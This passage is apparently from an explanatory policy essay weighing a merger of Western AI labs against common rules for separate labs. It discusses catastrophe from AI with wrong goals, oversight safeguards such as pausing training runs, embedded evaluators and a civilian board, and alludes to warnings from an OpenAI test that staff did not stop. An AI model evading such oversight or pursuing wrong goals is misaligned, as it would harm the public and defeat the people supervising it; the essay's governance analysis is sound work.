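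A Forethought note concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging the Western labs would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Much depends on how dangerous one thinks AI itself is. The note puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of such a catastrophe by a fifth but add 4 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. If the original risk is 10 percent, the merger lowers it by only 2 points, which makes the merger harmful on balance for anyone who considers the two outcomes equally terrible. If the original risk is 50 percent, the merger lowers it by 10 points and is worthwhile.

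### Which objections do the proposed safeguards answer?

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan has seven safety features, including the civilian board. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people and finally the board. Staff could also object anonymously through a representative. One team would audit the safety work, and another would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each new stage. The plan also includes a hard limit on how much AI systems could speed up the developer's research, a project to develop ways to verify international agreements, and a unit to study foreign progress and prepare for crises.

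| Objection to a single developer | Proposed safeguard | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The state would hurry to beat a rival | People who aren't building the AI estimate foreign progress; a supermajority of the board approves each stage | A president could nominate a board that favours speed |
| The supervisor would depend on the developer | The board gets the same access to data centres and staff as contractors on site | Few experts would work anywhere else |
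| One mistake would affect everything | A separate team pursues each approach to safety | The same leaders would judge all the results |
| Somebody could abuse the developer's power | The board decides only technical safety questions; the developer has emergency plans for a coup attempt from inside | The plotters might be the people in charge of the emergency plans |

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan is weak against abuse, which is unsurprising because she leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside its scope. It does better against accidents, since her reporting rules would have given OpenAI's early warnings a better chance of reaching someone who understood them. But the right to halt work helps only when people recognise the danger, and OpenAI's on-call staff considered stopping the test in June and decided not to.

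Congress could require most of these measures at each lab without merging them. Only a single developer could apply its pause threshold without worrying about a domestic rival, but that advantage would shrink if every lab had to follow the same threshold.

### Several labs under common rules

Belfield describes how rules for separate labs could become stricter over time. Labs would first tell the government about large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before starting a run. Regulators would also inspect data centres and could block a release after independent tests. Only compliant labs would be allowed to accumulate enough advanced chips for frontier training. This would give the government close to the control that supporters of consolidation want, without it having to buy the companies.

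Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could make such rules easier to enforce. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have noticed the message board in May. But a company could ignore what an evaluator finds, so the law would need to give evaluators access to records and let them report directly to an official who could stop the work. Evaluators should probably not tell one lab how close another is to a breakthrough, because in the race model that knowledge can make a close race more dangerous.

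Common rules would be less reliable than a single developer if officials could not enforce them against five powerful companies. The US government has so far preferred a voluntary accord. But a government that won't impose binding rules on separate labs may not supervise a merged one strictly either. Forethought similarly says that good versions of both arrangements depend on the government doing its job well.

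Security could still make merging the safer choice. If the government could protect one site against foreign spies but not five, strict training rules at five separate developers would not stop a spy from stealing a model and running it without any rules.
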